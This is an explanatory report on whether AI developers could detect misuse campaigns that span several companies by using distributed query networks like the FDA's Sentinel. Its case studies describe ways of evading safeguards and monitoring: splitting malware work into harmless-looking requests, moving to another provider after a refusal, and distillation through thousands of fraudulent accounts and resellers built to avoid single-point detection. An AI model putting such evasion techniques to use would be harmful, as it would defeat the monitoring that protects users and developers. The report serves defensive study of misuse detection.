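# Detecting AI misuse across developers without pooling their usage logs

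## Usage logs, misuse campaigns and drug-safety networks

Each AI developer monitors its systems for misuse using its own records. A misuse campaign is a coordinated effort by one actor or group to use AI systems for harm, usually through many accounts or sessions, and it can span several providers. A fraud ring might draft emails with OpenAI's model, build fake websites with Anthropic's and translate both with Google's. Each company would then have records of only part of the campaign, and that part would resemble ordinary work or, at worst, petty abuse.

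Pooling usage logs would let someone see a whole misuse campaign, but the logs contain private conversations and confidential business material, so few developers or customers would agree to it. Drug regulators had a similar problem with medical records. In the United States, they addressed it with a distributed query network, in which a central body sends a query to each data holder, and the holder runs it on its own machines and returns only summary results. AI developers could in principle query their own logs the same way.

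### What the logs hold and why developers guard them

A usage log is a developer's stored record of who used its AI system, when, what the user asked and how the system answered. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the data it collects from users of consumer products such as ChatGPT, including name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. It also lists the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), browser, device and time of each request, along with prompts and uploaded files. Business customers often use the same models through an API, an interface that lets their own software call the model. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, "abuse monitoring logs" for the API may hold prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are automated programs that score text for signs of abuse. Logs of AI agents include tool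 calls, which are the model's requests for other software to run commands, search or change files. Developers also record the actions they take on an account, such as a warning or a ban.

A single account in these logs can represent many people. When a company builds an app on the API, the AI developer may see one business account for thousands of users.

The text is also deleted quickly. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a standard retention period of 30 days for API inputs and outputs, but up to two years for chats that its classifiers flag as violations and up to seven years for the classifiers' scores. Because the longer periods cover what a classifier has already caught, the records of a campaign split into harmless-looking pieces are likely to be deleted after a month.

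The most obvious reason to guard usage logs is privacy, since people tell chatbots about their health, money and families. Contracts with business customers are another reason. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) includes financial records, health data, confidential plans and proprietary research among the material its customers handle, and some of those customers have agreements under which OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses. Developers also have trade secrets to protect, because their logs show how many customers they have, what those customers use the model for, and which kinds of abuse the model's safeguards miss.

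In June 2026, Anthropic began to require 30 days' data retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse shows only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a passage in which the company expected the rule to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success". OpenAI took the opposite approach in August with Private Safety Processing. Its automated programs look for patterns across a customer's interactions, in storage whose location or encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but not the text behind it. Anthropic moved in the same direction in September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an optional arrangement, worked out with more than 100 customers, that keeps the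 monitored data in the customer's own cloud account and sends alerts straight to the customer.

A query network is more limited when the customer holds the text. The developer might still be able to count alerts, but it could not search old conversations for something nobody had thought to look for at the time.

### Three tasks that need different answers

"Detecting misuse across developers" can mean looking up a known actor, finding an unknown campaign or measuring a shared failure. Each task needs different data, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

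A developer looking up a known actor or prompt starts with something it already has, such as a banned account's email address, a payment card or a distinctive prompt, and wants to know whether any other developer has seen it. Private set intersection suits this job because it is a cryptographic method that lets two parties learn which items their lists share and nothing else about the lists. It fails when an actor opens a new account with a new email address and card, because there is then nothing to match.

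An unknown campaign has no name to search for, so the network would have to count some kind of behaviour at every developer and test whether the total is unusual. A count higher than chance would explain is a signal, which needs investigation before it can be treated as a finding. Any such count needs a validated definition, meaning a rule for finding a kind of event in the records, with error rates measured against checked cases. Research on single developers suggests what the rule might look like. *Magnet* (2026) has experts break an attack into its components, then tracks how many of them one user has gathered over separate sessions. Its example is a user who requests a login form in one conversation and email-sending code in another, neither of them suspicious alone. The method depends on knowing that both conversations belong to the same user. Nobody knows this across companies, so a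 network would have to establish the link or do without it.

An incident pattern is the same kind of failure or harm recurring across users or AI systems, and it can occur without an attacker. For example, several models might give the same dangerous advice about a drug dose, or several agents might delete files that users had told them to leave alone. The goal is to measure the failure rate, which is the number of failures divided by the number of uses, and this doesn't require identifying anyone. Secure aggregation and differential privacy both suit this task. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals the sum of several parties' numbers without revealing the individual numbers. Differential privacy adds random noise to a result so that it barely depends on any one person's data. A smaller value of its parameter, epsilon, means more noise and stronger protection.

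Drug-safety networks mostly measure rates of harm among people who took a product, which is close to measuring a shared failure. Their record is weaker evidence about finding a misuse campaign, because the people running one try to stay hidden, for example by opening new accounts, and patients don't. It is barely evidence at all about looking up a known actor.

### How medicine came to query records where they lie

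Pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale, exists because pre-approval trials are too small to reveal rare harms. Suppose a drug seriously injures one user in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people would have about a 74% chance (0.9999 to the power 3,000) of containing no case. It would need about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of containing at least one. Testing an AI model before release has the same limitation when a failure occurs once in a million conversations.

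The older remedy is voluntary reporting, in which doctors, patients and manufacturers tell a regulator about suspected side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handled about 6 million reports a year in seven databases before it began to merge them in 2026. The number of reports is a poor measure of how often drugs cause harm. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* (Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of 37 studies in which a median of 94% of drug reactions went unreported. Reports also rise when a drug is in the news, whether or not it has become more dangerous.

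Above all, voluntary reports lack a denominator, the number of people who took the drug. Five hundred reports of bleeding would suggest a much higher risk if 10,000 people took the drug than if ten million did. The FDA warns that nobody can use the reports to estimate how often an event occurs. Omachonu and colleagues contrast this passive surveillance, which relies on people submitting reports, with active surveillance, in which investigators search existing insurance claims and health records for harm. Those records also cover people who took the drug and stayed well, so they provide the denominator.

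The American network grew out of problems with the arthritis drug rofecoxib (Vioxx), which the FDA approved in 1999. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* recounts what followed. In June 2000 the FDA received a trial in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, against 0.1% on the older drug naproxen, but the first explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. Label warnings followed in April 2002. The manufacturer withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial showed more heart attacks and strokes than on placebo, and by then over 80 million people had taken it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*. *Don’t sell out safety* credits cases like this one with prompting the FDA Amendments Act of 2007, in which Congress ordered a system of active surveillance.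 The targets, according to Brown (2016) in *Distributed data network architecture*, were access to data on 25 million people by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012. The FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative in 2008 to meet them.

Rofecoxib differs slightly from the usual examples of rare side effects because the harm it caused, heart attacks, is common. A doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect a painkiller. A trial had detected the danger four years before the drug was withdrawn, but people disagreed about what the result meant. Faster counting from a second source would have helped settle that disagreement, though someone would still have had to act on the answer.

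Sentinel is the FDA's distributed query network for monitoring the safety of medical products. Its data partners, mainly health insurers and care providers, keep their own data and run the network's queries on it. The coordinating centre writes the queries, sends them out and combines the answers. Partners first convert their records to a common data model, an agreed layout and vocabulary, so that the same program can run on all of them. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works*, partners remove or mask directly identifying details during that conversion and send back only deidentified results. The part of Sentinel that US law requires, made up of its standard data and tools, is called Active Risk Identification and Analysis (ARIA). Sentinel's studies have contributed to changes in drug labels.

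### The alternatives to a query network

A central database is the most powerful arrangement, because an analyst with every record in one place can follow a person across sources and ask follow-up questions without going back to the data holders. Brown, who worked on Sentinel, advises doing the work inside a single institution whenever possible. A central store of AI logs would have serious drawbacks, though. Thieves could attack it, courts could subpoena it, and it would directly conflict with what developers have just promised their business customers. The FDA keeps a central database of reports that people wrote to submit to it, while the full medical records stay with Sentinel's partners. AI developers could similarly pool short incident reports while each keeps its own conversations.

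A lighter option is to exchange indicators, such as known bad addresses, files or accounts. Child protection has long used this approach. *Position* (2026) notes that AI developers can obtain hashes (short fingerprints computed from files) of known child sexual abuse material from bodies such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and check uploads against them. For security threats, *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a government-run centre where frontier developers, data centre operators and national security agencies would share what they learn about attacks. It criticises a related US government plan for covering the industries that use AI but not the companies that build it. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, can already exchange some information through it. Indicators are useful for looking up a known actor but little use against a campaign that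 nobody has noticed, because somebody must find the first bad account before there is anything to share.

Developers and outsiders can also publish what they find. Companies describe campaigns they have stopped, and public databases collect incidents from the news. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) goes further and proposes a system, modeled on those in medicine and transport, through which developers and users would report harms after release. A major advantage of published reports is that researchers and small developers can read them. But like voluntary drug reports, they don't show how many people were exposed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), which tries to track how types of AI harm emerge and spread, concludes that accurate monitoring depends on better reporting of how much people use the systems.

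A query network could supply that figure, because the logs record uneventful uses as well as harmful ones. It requires more work from its members than the lighter options do, since they have to agree on a format and on definitions before the first query. It also provides less information than a central database would, and in its basic form it cannot detect when the same person appears at two sites. Brown cautions that Sentinel's own headcount may include people twice if they changed health plans. Someone who uses four AI systems in a week would likewise be counted as four people.

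### What feasibility depends on

The network can detect a campaign only if it leaves traces that a shared rule can pick out, the records containing them still exist, and the traces at several developers add up to more than an ordinary week's variation. With enough work on definitions, this seems achievable for measuring a shared failure, but it is far from obvious that it can be done for a careful group that sends a handful of unremarkable requests to each company.

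This approach may be too slow for detecting AI misuse. Brown describes a test query in PCORnet, a similar American medical research network. At the 18 sites he lists, the program took between less than a minute and five and a half hours to run, but the replies took between one and 24 days to arrive, so nearly all of the delay lay outside the computing. A 24-day wait is tolerable when patients will be taking a drug for years, but it is poorly suited to logs that are deleted after 30 days and attackers who may have moved on within a week.

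It is unclear whether AI developers would be willing, or legally able, to take part in such a network. Sentinel was backed by an act of Congress and operates under the FDA's public health authority, yet its partners still control every use of their data. AI developers compete with one another, and a company that reports a high count of abuse gives journalists and lawyers material to use against it. The legal position varies within a single company. OpenAI's privacy policy allows it to share personal data with "industry peers" to detect or prevent fraud and other illegal activity, but the policy does not cover content that business customers send through the API, which their contracts govern.

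## What separate monitoring misses and what developers already share

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much AI misuse crosses from one developer to another. The public evidence consists of individual cases, mostly from developers' threat reports about accounts they have banned. OpenAI's reports are useful because its investigators note when a user mentions another company's model. These reports show that some actors use several developers' systems, but they are much weaker evidence that a campaign can look minor to every developer and still be serious in total, which is the situation a query network would be meant to detect.

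### Actors who used more than one company's models

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) lists the use of several models as a growing trend among the groups the company had banned. In one example, OpenAI shut down an operation it called A2Z in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation (a covert attempt to sway public opinion) on its own systems, and OpenAI worked out that the same actor was behind both. OpenAI credits Anthropic's published report for the discovery, so the link depended on Anthropic describing the case in enough detail for OpenAI to recognise it. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) took the match as a sign that the actor was using both tools. The dates also fit an actor that switched to Claude after losing its ChatGPT accounts, which would mean that OpenAI's ban moved the operation to a competitor.

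In the other cases, OpenAI learned about the second model from what people typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation, "No Bell", that placed pro-Russian articles on African news sites. The user behind it asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. On another occasion, the user asked ChatGPT to alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made, and the picture later became the banner of a Facebook page about Kenya. Google's records of this work might have shown only someone making illustrations.

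The people running a Russian operation called "Stop News" had ChatGPT write a video script in Russian, then split the script into two-sentence pieces and asked for a video prompt for each. OpenAI found a TikTok video whose images matched the prompts, but it could not tell which company's model had made them. Another developer's logs might have shown whether its model was used. If the operators pasted the prompts in unchanged, that developer's records would have contained ChatGPT's exact wording, at least until the retention period ended.

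OpenAI also banned a group of Chinese-language accounts whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and US think tanks. The group used ChatGPT to write phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files) and to fix its hacking tools. It then asked how to automate the phishing with DeepSeek's model, which would collect addresses from the web and write a message suited to each person. OpenAI could not confirm that the group ever built this. Some of OpenAI's evidence about the group's identity came from outside the company. Two security firms had already described an overlapping group, and someone had opened one of the ChatGPT accounts with an email address reportedly used to send phishing messages.

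The most revealing user, who had links to Chinese law enforcement, asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports the user pasted in mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen models running on the operation's own computers. OpenAI then searched the open web and found the campaign's hashtag on several platforms, where hardly anyone had engaged with it.

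A refusal in one company's log can therefore mean that the user has taken a plan elsewhere. OpenAI learned of the move in this case because the user returned to the same account and described what had happened, but a monitoring system cannot rely on users doing that.

### The distillation campaigns

The largest documented cases involve distillation, training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can also distil another company's model without permission, by sending it huge numbers of requests and training on the answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese firms did this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which generated over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot AI more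 than 3.4 million and DeepSeek more than 150,000.

That works out at roughly 700 exchanges per account, which would not necessarily stand out for a heavy user. The prompts could also look ordinary. Thousands of people might reasonably write something similar to Anthropic's example, which tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The company became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. With DeepSeek, it also noticed identical usage patterns, synchronised timing and shared payment methods.

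Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the firms bought it through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

To work out who was responsible, Anthropic compared internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests and the servers the accounts used. Some of the Moonshot data matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans. In some cases, industry partners confirmed that they had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. This is good evidence that comparing records across companies helps, although Anthropic does not name the partners or say what they compared. As far as Anthropic has disclosed, the comparison helped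 identify who was behind a campaign it could already see.

Other developers have reported similar attacks. Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries against Gemini, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes that OpenAI has also accused Chinese firms of distilling its models.

In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, combined these accusations in advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The advisory names six firms, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three that Anthropic named. The agencies allege that the firms took billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The firms allegedly spread their requests over several providers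 "to avoid single-point detection" and had software that switched to another route when a developer blocked one. The agencies recommend that model developers, cloud companies and API aggregators, which resell many companies' models through one interface, correlate what they see.

If that allegation is right, it is the strongest public evidence for cross-developer detection, because it describes attackers who planned around each company monitoring only its own systems. But some of the advisory's details are unreliable. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period, and R1 was released at the start of 2025. The mistake doesn't refute the general accusation, which rests partly on what the developers saw themselves, but it is a reason not to rely on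 the model-by-model lists.

The accusers also have their own interests. Anthropic cites the campaigns to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. The three firms it named had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The Chinese embassy called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

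Distillation is an unusual kind of misuse because it requires many exchanges, which makes it hard to hide even from a company working alone. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign of thirteen million exchanges while it was still running. DeepSeek's campaign, with 150,000 exchanges, or about 1% of the total, is closer to what a cross-developer network is meant to catch. Anthropic recognised it by coordination between accounts, which would be harder to detect if the accounts were divided among four companies. A fraud ring or phishing group might need only a few hundred requests in all.

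### What developers share now

The main formal channel for sharing information between developers is the Frontier Model Forum. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as its six members. All the members signed an agreement to exchange safety and security information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes the agreement as voluntary.

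Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what members can share under the agreement. They can share weaknesses in their models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They can also share threats, but the Forum defines these as attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. Distillation through fraudulent accounts fits that definition well. A romance scam that uses ChatGPT to translate its messages does not obviously fit, because the scammer uses the model much as any customer would. The same is true of most influence operations. Members may discuss such cases anyway, but the published scope doesn't mention them.

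By February 2026, members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (2026). The Forum had used some of it to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and computer security. The update gives no figures for how much members shared or how quickly, so outsiders cannot tell whether a warning reaches the other five companies in an hour or a month. Speed matters because misuse campaigns can change quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

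The agreement also leaves out companies that a cross-developer investigation would need. The six members do not include the developer of Grok, one of the four model families in the government advisory, or DeepSeek, whose models appear repeatedly in OpenAI's cases. The Forum plans to trial sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that companies need clearer frameworks and protections before they will share more.

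Companies also share information with each other directly. For all three hacking cases in its October 2025 report, OpenAI told partners about the indicators it had found. Anthropic sends indicators from the distillation campaigns to other AI developers, cloud providers and government authorities. OpenAI also describes an exchange with Meta about scam operations, which led to further investigations and bans. Meta owns WhatsApp and Facebook, where scammers find their victims, while OpenAI sees them drafting and translating. A tip from a messaging platform may therefore be more useful against scams than one from another AI developer, whose records would mostly show the same activity OpenAI already sees.

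The US government has encouraged this sharing without requiring it. CISA (2025), the federal cybersecurity agency, published a playbook of voluntary procedures for sharing information about AI security. In April 2026 the White House promised in a memo to give companies information about distillation attacks and help them coordinate, a response that Lawfare found underwhelming. The agencies were still telling companies in their September advisory to set up intelligence sharing across organisations, which suggests that they did not think the existing channels were enough.

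Most of the information companies share about particular actors through these channels consists of indicators, so one company must already have noticed the actor. The Forum's published categories don't include routine counts of how often a behaviour occurs at each company or how many accounts each company examined. Without those counts, six members could each see a small rise in the same suspicious behaviour, and none would have a reason to mention it.

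### The case that separate monitoring is enough

A single developer can learn a lot by combining its own logs with public information. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. In one of its later cases, a user connected with a Russian media network called Rybar had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt. Investigators searched for the text and found six of the posts on X, each under a different account. In another case, a scam centre sent one of its text messages to an OpenAI investigator.

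Criminals also tend to tell chatbots about their work. One network in Cambodia that was running a romance scam against Indonesian men asked ChatGPT for help with its accounts, its website and daily reports estimating how much money it could take from each victim. OpenAI could see most of the business from its own records, although it could not verify the amounts. It did not need any other developer's logs to justify a ban.

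Splitting an attack between companies is inconvenient for the attacker, too. A Russian-speaking malware developer whom OpenAI banned had learned that the company's model refused openly malicious requests, so they asked for harmless-looking components instead, such as code to read a browser's stored passwords. Someone could divide this sort of work among several AI systems, but the developer used only a small number of accounts and kept returning to the same code across many conversations. Moving each piece to a different company would have meant explaining the program again every time and fitting the results together by hand. AI agents could make this easier, so the inconvenience may not protect anyone for long.

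OpenAI's October 2025 and February 2026 reports contain 14 case studies, at least four of which mention other developers' models. Only one, the "No Bell" operation, provides good evidence that the actor used a model hosted by another Forum member. The video model in "Stop News" is unidentified. The phishing group was asking about DeepSeek, and the Chinese law enforcement campaign referred to models on its own machines. A query network of the six Forum members could therefore have found related activity in one of the four cases, or in two if another member hosted the "Stop News" video model.

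This proportion shouldn't be treated as a rate, since OpenAI chose which cases to publish. A developer is more likely to publish a case if the evidence is clear, and a link to another company is clearest when the user is careless enough to mention it. A group that divided ordinary-looking requests among four companies and never referred to one while using another would probably not appear in any threat report. The published cases therefore set a minimum for cross-developer misuse but are little help in estimating the total. The apparent growth is also hard to interpret, because users have a larger number of capable models to choose from than in 2024 and investigators now know to look for cross-developer cases.

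The record reasonably supports sharing information about known actors, but the case for searching for unknown campaigns is more speculative. No published example shows a campaign that every developer had dismissed and that became visible when they combined their counts, but nobody has been combining the counts. A small trial on one well-defined behaviour would test this better than another year of threat reports.

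### What no log network could see

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. When people run it on their own computers, its developer receives no record of what they do with it. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that by 2026 threat actors would run their models locally and developers would no longer see their activities. The Chinese campaign against Takaichi suggests that some have done so. But OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group, probably in China, that still used ChatGPT to pose as Americans in social media posts about US data centres. We can't tell from OpenAI's reports how many actors have left, because the company can only report on those who still use its models.

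Attackers who move to a local model can still leave traces on monitored services. The user in the Takaichi case still preferred ChatGPT for editing reports, and the phishing group did its research there before considering DeepSeek. A network might detect the preparation or paperwork for a campaign whose main work happened elsewhere. But a falling count would not show that misuse had fallen, since the count would also fall if attackers switched to software that nobody monitors.

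Hosted services have gaps as well, including the business accounts for which developers keep no text. The government advisory also describes aggregators that automatically obscure details about their users, and a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hides where requests come from. The developer still has a log of the requests, but the account holder is the reseller. A network that counts accounts could therefore count one campaign as 20,000 customers, or hundreds of unrelated customers as one.

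The last large gap comes from developers who don't join, and they are unlikely to be a random selection. A company accused of distilling its competitors' models has little reason to help them detect distillation, and a service that attracts customers by promising not to monitor them would lose its selling point by joining. Attackers can find out which developers are members, so if the network worked well, some would move to a capable service outside it.

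## How a question runs through a distributed network

A developer that joined a query network would agree to run someone else's program on its own usage logs. Sentinel's data partners have done this with medical records since 2010. Their databases now include about 139 million people whose records are still growing, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *Active Surveillance of Medical Product Use in the FDA's Sentinel*.

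### One Sentinel query from start to finish

The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* describes a study of whether three blood thinners, apixaban, dabigatran and rivaroxaban, raise the risk of severe bleeding from the womb. In *A Query Workflow Design to Perform Automatable Distributed Regression Analysis*, Her, Malenfant and colleagues (2018) explain how FDA and Sentinel staff first turn a question into parameters a computer can use. They choose the drug codes that count as taking the drug, the diagnosis codes that count as the harm, and the patients to leave out. They also list the confounders, other differences between patients that could distort the result. No data has left any partner at this stage, and the FDA can still drop the question.

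The coordinating centre, which Sentinel calls its Operations Center, then prepares the program. Most queries use a standard tool. *Healthcare Data Sharing and Innovative Analytic Development* (Popovic, 2017) describes it as about 35 blocks of code for the statistics software SAS, with several dozen settings such as study dates, age groups and the outcome definition. Staff fill in the settings, test the program and post it on a secure web portal. Every partner runs the same code, so the results come back in the same layout and the centre can add them up.

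The portal gives nobody access to a partner's computers. The FDA has no direct access to the records either, according to its *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access*. An application at the partner's end notifies staff that a query has arrived, and they download the package, review it and run it. A partner that objects to a query can refuse to run it. Of the 16 Sentinel partners that answered a survey by Her and colleagues, 11 moved the files by hand between the application and the place where the program runs.

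Each query uses four folders on the partner's side. One holds the program and another holds the code lists and settings it needs. When the program runs, it picks out the relevant patients and writes their records, without identifying details, to a third folder that stays behind the partner's firewall. It writes the summary, such as the number of people who took each drug and the number who bled, to the fourth. Only the files in the fourth folder are sent outside the partner's network, and the partner's staff review them first and can hold anything back.

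Partners normally send only summaries, but the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies* allows them to send information about individual patients, without direct identifiers, when a question specifically requires it. The policy's example is a list of people who received particular vaccines on particular dates. If a partner sends names or other direct identifiers by mistake, the centre must return or destroy them immediately, according to an FDA privacy assessment (2025).

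The centre combines the results and usually gives the FDA the total and each partner's figures, in most cases without the partners' names. Partners have much less control once they have submitted their results. The FDA has unlimited rights to use the results for Sentinel's public health purposes, although the centre needs each partner's permission to reuse them in a different Sentinel activity. The policy also prohibits publishing a partner's confidential business information without its consent, unless the law requires it. An AI developer would therefore need to consider how a query's results might later be used before it submitted them, because it could not withdraw them afterwards.

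### Counting, comparing and repeating

Sentinel divides its analyses into three levels. Level 1 is descriptive, such as counting how many people started a drug or how many of them had a bleed. Level 2 compares groups. Doctors may prescribe a new blood thinner to sicker patients than those who get an old one, so a fair comparison has to allow for this. Sentinel often does so by comparing patients with similar propensity scores, which estimate how likely each patient was to receive one drug rather than the other. Level 3 repeats an analysis as new records arrive, so that analysts can detect a harm while people are still starting the drug. Each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold for raising an alarm has to account for the repeats.

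Most of Sentinel's analyses are counts. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) lists 106 descriptive analyses over the three years, after removing two duplicate entries, and 45 comparative ones. Another 13 searched for unexpected harms without specifying an outcome in advance. For AI developers, a single count of accounts that show some behaviour would be a Level 1 analysis. Running that count every week with an alarm threshold would be Level 3.

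A centre can easily combine counts if each partner returns both the number of events and the number of patients, but it can't calculate the combined rate from percentages alone. If one partner finds 10 bleeds among 1,000 patients and another finds 10 among 100,000, the average of the two rates is about 0.5%, but the combined rate is 20 in 101,000, or about 0.02%.

Comparisons are harder because researchers designed many of the methods for a single database containing every patient's age, illnesses and prescriptions. Sentinel has to adapt those methods to get the same results from summaries. One example is regression, a standard way to estimate the effect of one factor while holding others constant. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a bleed, the software guesses the effects, measures how badly the guess predicts what happened, and improves it. It repeats this until the estimates settle, using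 every patient's record in each round.

Distributed regression gets around this by dividing each round between the partners. The centre sends them all the current guess, b. Partner number k then calculates two summaries from its own patients. The first, U<sub>k</sub>, adds up the prediction errors for each factor. The second, I<sub>k</sub>, is a grid of numbers that measures how quickly those errors would change if the guess changed. The centre adds up the replies from all K partners and calculates an improved guess:

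new b = b + (I<sub>1</sub> + I<sub>2</sub> + … + I<sub>K</sub>)<sup>−1</sup> × (U<sub>1</sub> + U<sub>2</sub> + … + U<sub>K</sub>)

These sums equal those a pooled database would produce, so the final estimates also match, apart from rounding. No patient's record leaves a partner, but every partner has to reply in every round. Her et al. automated the exchange with small text files that trigger the next step when they appear in a folder. Partners can still transfer the files manually, which takes much more work but lets them read each file before it leaves.

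Human error, incompatible software versions and firewalls can also cause problems, according to *Distributed Regression Analysis Application in Large Distributed Data Networks*, which tested the method in Sentinel. A simpler option is for each partner to run its own regression and send the result to the centre, which averages the results. This takes one round, but it works poorly when individual partners have very few cases, which is the situation a cross-developer network is meant for.

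### How old the records are

A query can find only data that the partners have already converted. Sentinel's partners refresh their converted data every 3 to 12 months. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some of them also contributed to a smaller database that they refreshed every one to two months. It covered a subset of patients and had no records from before 2017. Before a refreshed database can be used in studies, the partner has to run software that checks more than 900 parameters and deal with the errors it finds.

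Few public accounts of AI misuse give dates precise enough to establish how long a campaign typically lasts, but the dated ones suggest that these intervals are too long. MiniMax redirected much of its distillation traffic within a day, and the campaign against Takaichi apparently went ahead within about two weeks of ChatGPT's refusal. Some actors last much longer, such as the one behind A2Z, whom OpenAI banned in 2024 and Anthropic exposed in 2025. A quarterly refresh might record an actor like that but would be too slow to follow a change of tactics.

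In an AI network, deletion of logs would cause more trouble than delays in refreshing the data. An insurer still has its January claims in April, but an AI developer that deleted ordinary conversations after 30 days and refreshed its converted data once a quarter would capture only the last month of each quarter. An AI network would need to refresh at least monthly, and preferably weekly. This may be easier than in medicine, because a developer's systems record each request as it happens, while insurance claims take time to process.

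### Who writes the code in DARWIN EU and OHDSI

DARWIN EU, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) set up in 2022, is organised much like Sentinel. The EMA's *Data Analysis and Real World Interrogation Network (DARWIN EU)* describes the agency as the network's main user, with a central role in funding it. Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam runs the coordinating centre. According to DARWIN EU's *Study Execution*, the EMA formally decides whether a study goes ahead, and each participating data partner signs a work order with its tasks, budget and deadlines. The centre develops the code. Partners can decline to join a study, but those that accept run the code themselves and return aggregated results, as DARWIN EU's *Why join the data network?* explains.

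The process is slow even for a network with 40 partners and a permanent staff. In the year to February 2026, the median study took 4.8 months from approval of its plan to results, according to the EMA's *Real-world evidence framework to support EU regulatory decision-making*. Review boards at the partners' own institutions took between 14 and 78 days to approve a study, with a median of 23. Regulators want answers within weeks, which the EMA considers incompatible with separate approval for each study. Eight partners now have blanket approval instead. AI developers could use blanket approval for a short list of routine counts and keep individual review for anything new.

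OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics) is an open research network with no regulator in charge. A research team writes the code for its own study and invites other members to run it on their databases. A researcher may lead one study and act as a data partner in the next.

*Best Practices to Design, Plan, and Execute Large-Scale Federated Analyses* (Burkard, Camprubi and colleagues, 2025) describes a large study of drug shortages run this way. The team approached OHDSI's European network of about 200 database holders. Of these, 92 expressed interest, 67 returned an initial check of whether their data was suitable, and 54 sent results. The team excluded two of the 54 because they did not provide their ethics approval in time. The schedule covered 20 months, from drafting the plan to submitting a paper. Partners received no payment for this study, although an earlier grant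 had paid to convert their data on condition that they join at least one study.

An arrangement like OHDSI's would suit a developer that has just discovered a new kind of fraud, since it could write the query itself and send it to the others without waiting for a regulator. But the others would be running a competitor's code on their customers' conversations, and would want to inspect it carefully. It would also matter more if a member didn't take part. A study of drug use across Europe can manage with 52 databases out of 200, but an AI network might have only four members, one of them with half the accounts.

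### A query about fake bank login pages

Suppose four developers, A, B, C and D, belong to a query network. The coordinating centre wants to know how many accounts ask each week for fake bank login pages, which criminals use to collect passwords. DARWIN EU has a ready-made analysis with a similar structure. As DARWIN EU's *Common Analytics* describes it, the program counts the people using a drug in each week or month and divides by the whole population in the database. The developers receive a query with these settings:

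| Field | Setting |
|---|---|
| Period | The last four complete weeks |
| Unit | Accounts, each counted at most once a week |
| Match | At least one request for a web page that imitates a real bank's login page, even if the AI system refused |
| Denominator | All accounts that asked for any web page that week |
| Exclusions | The developer's own test accounts, and accounts whose text it does not store |
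| Output | One row per week, with no names, prompts or internet addresses |
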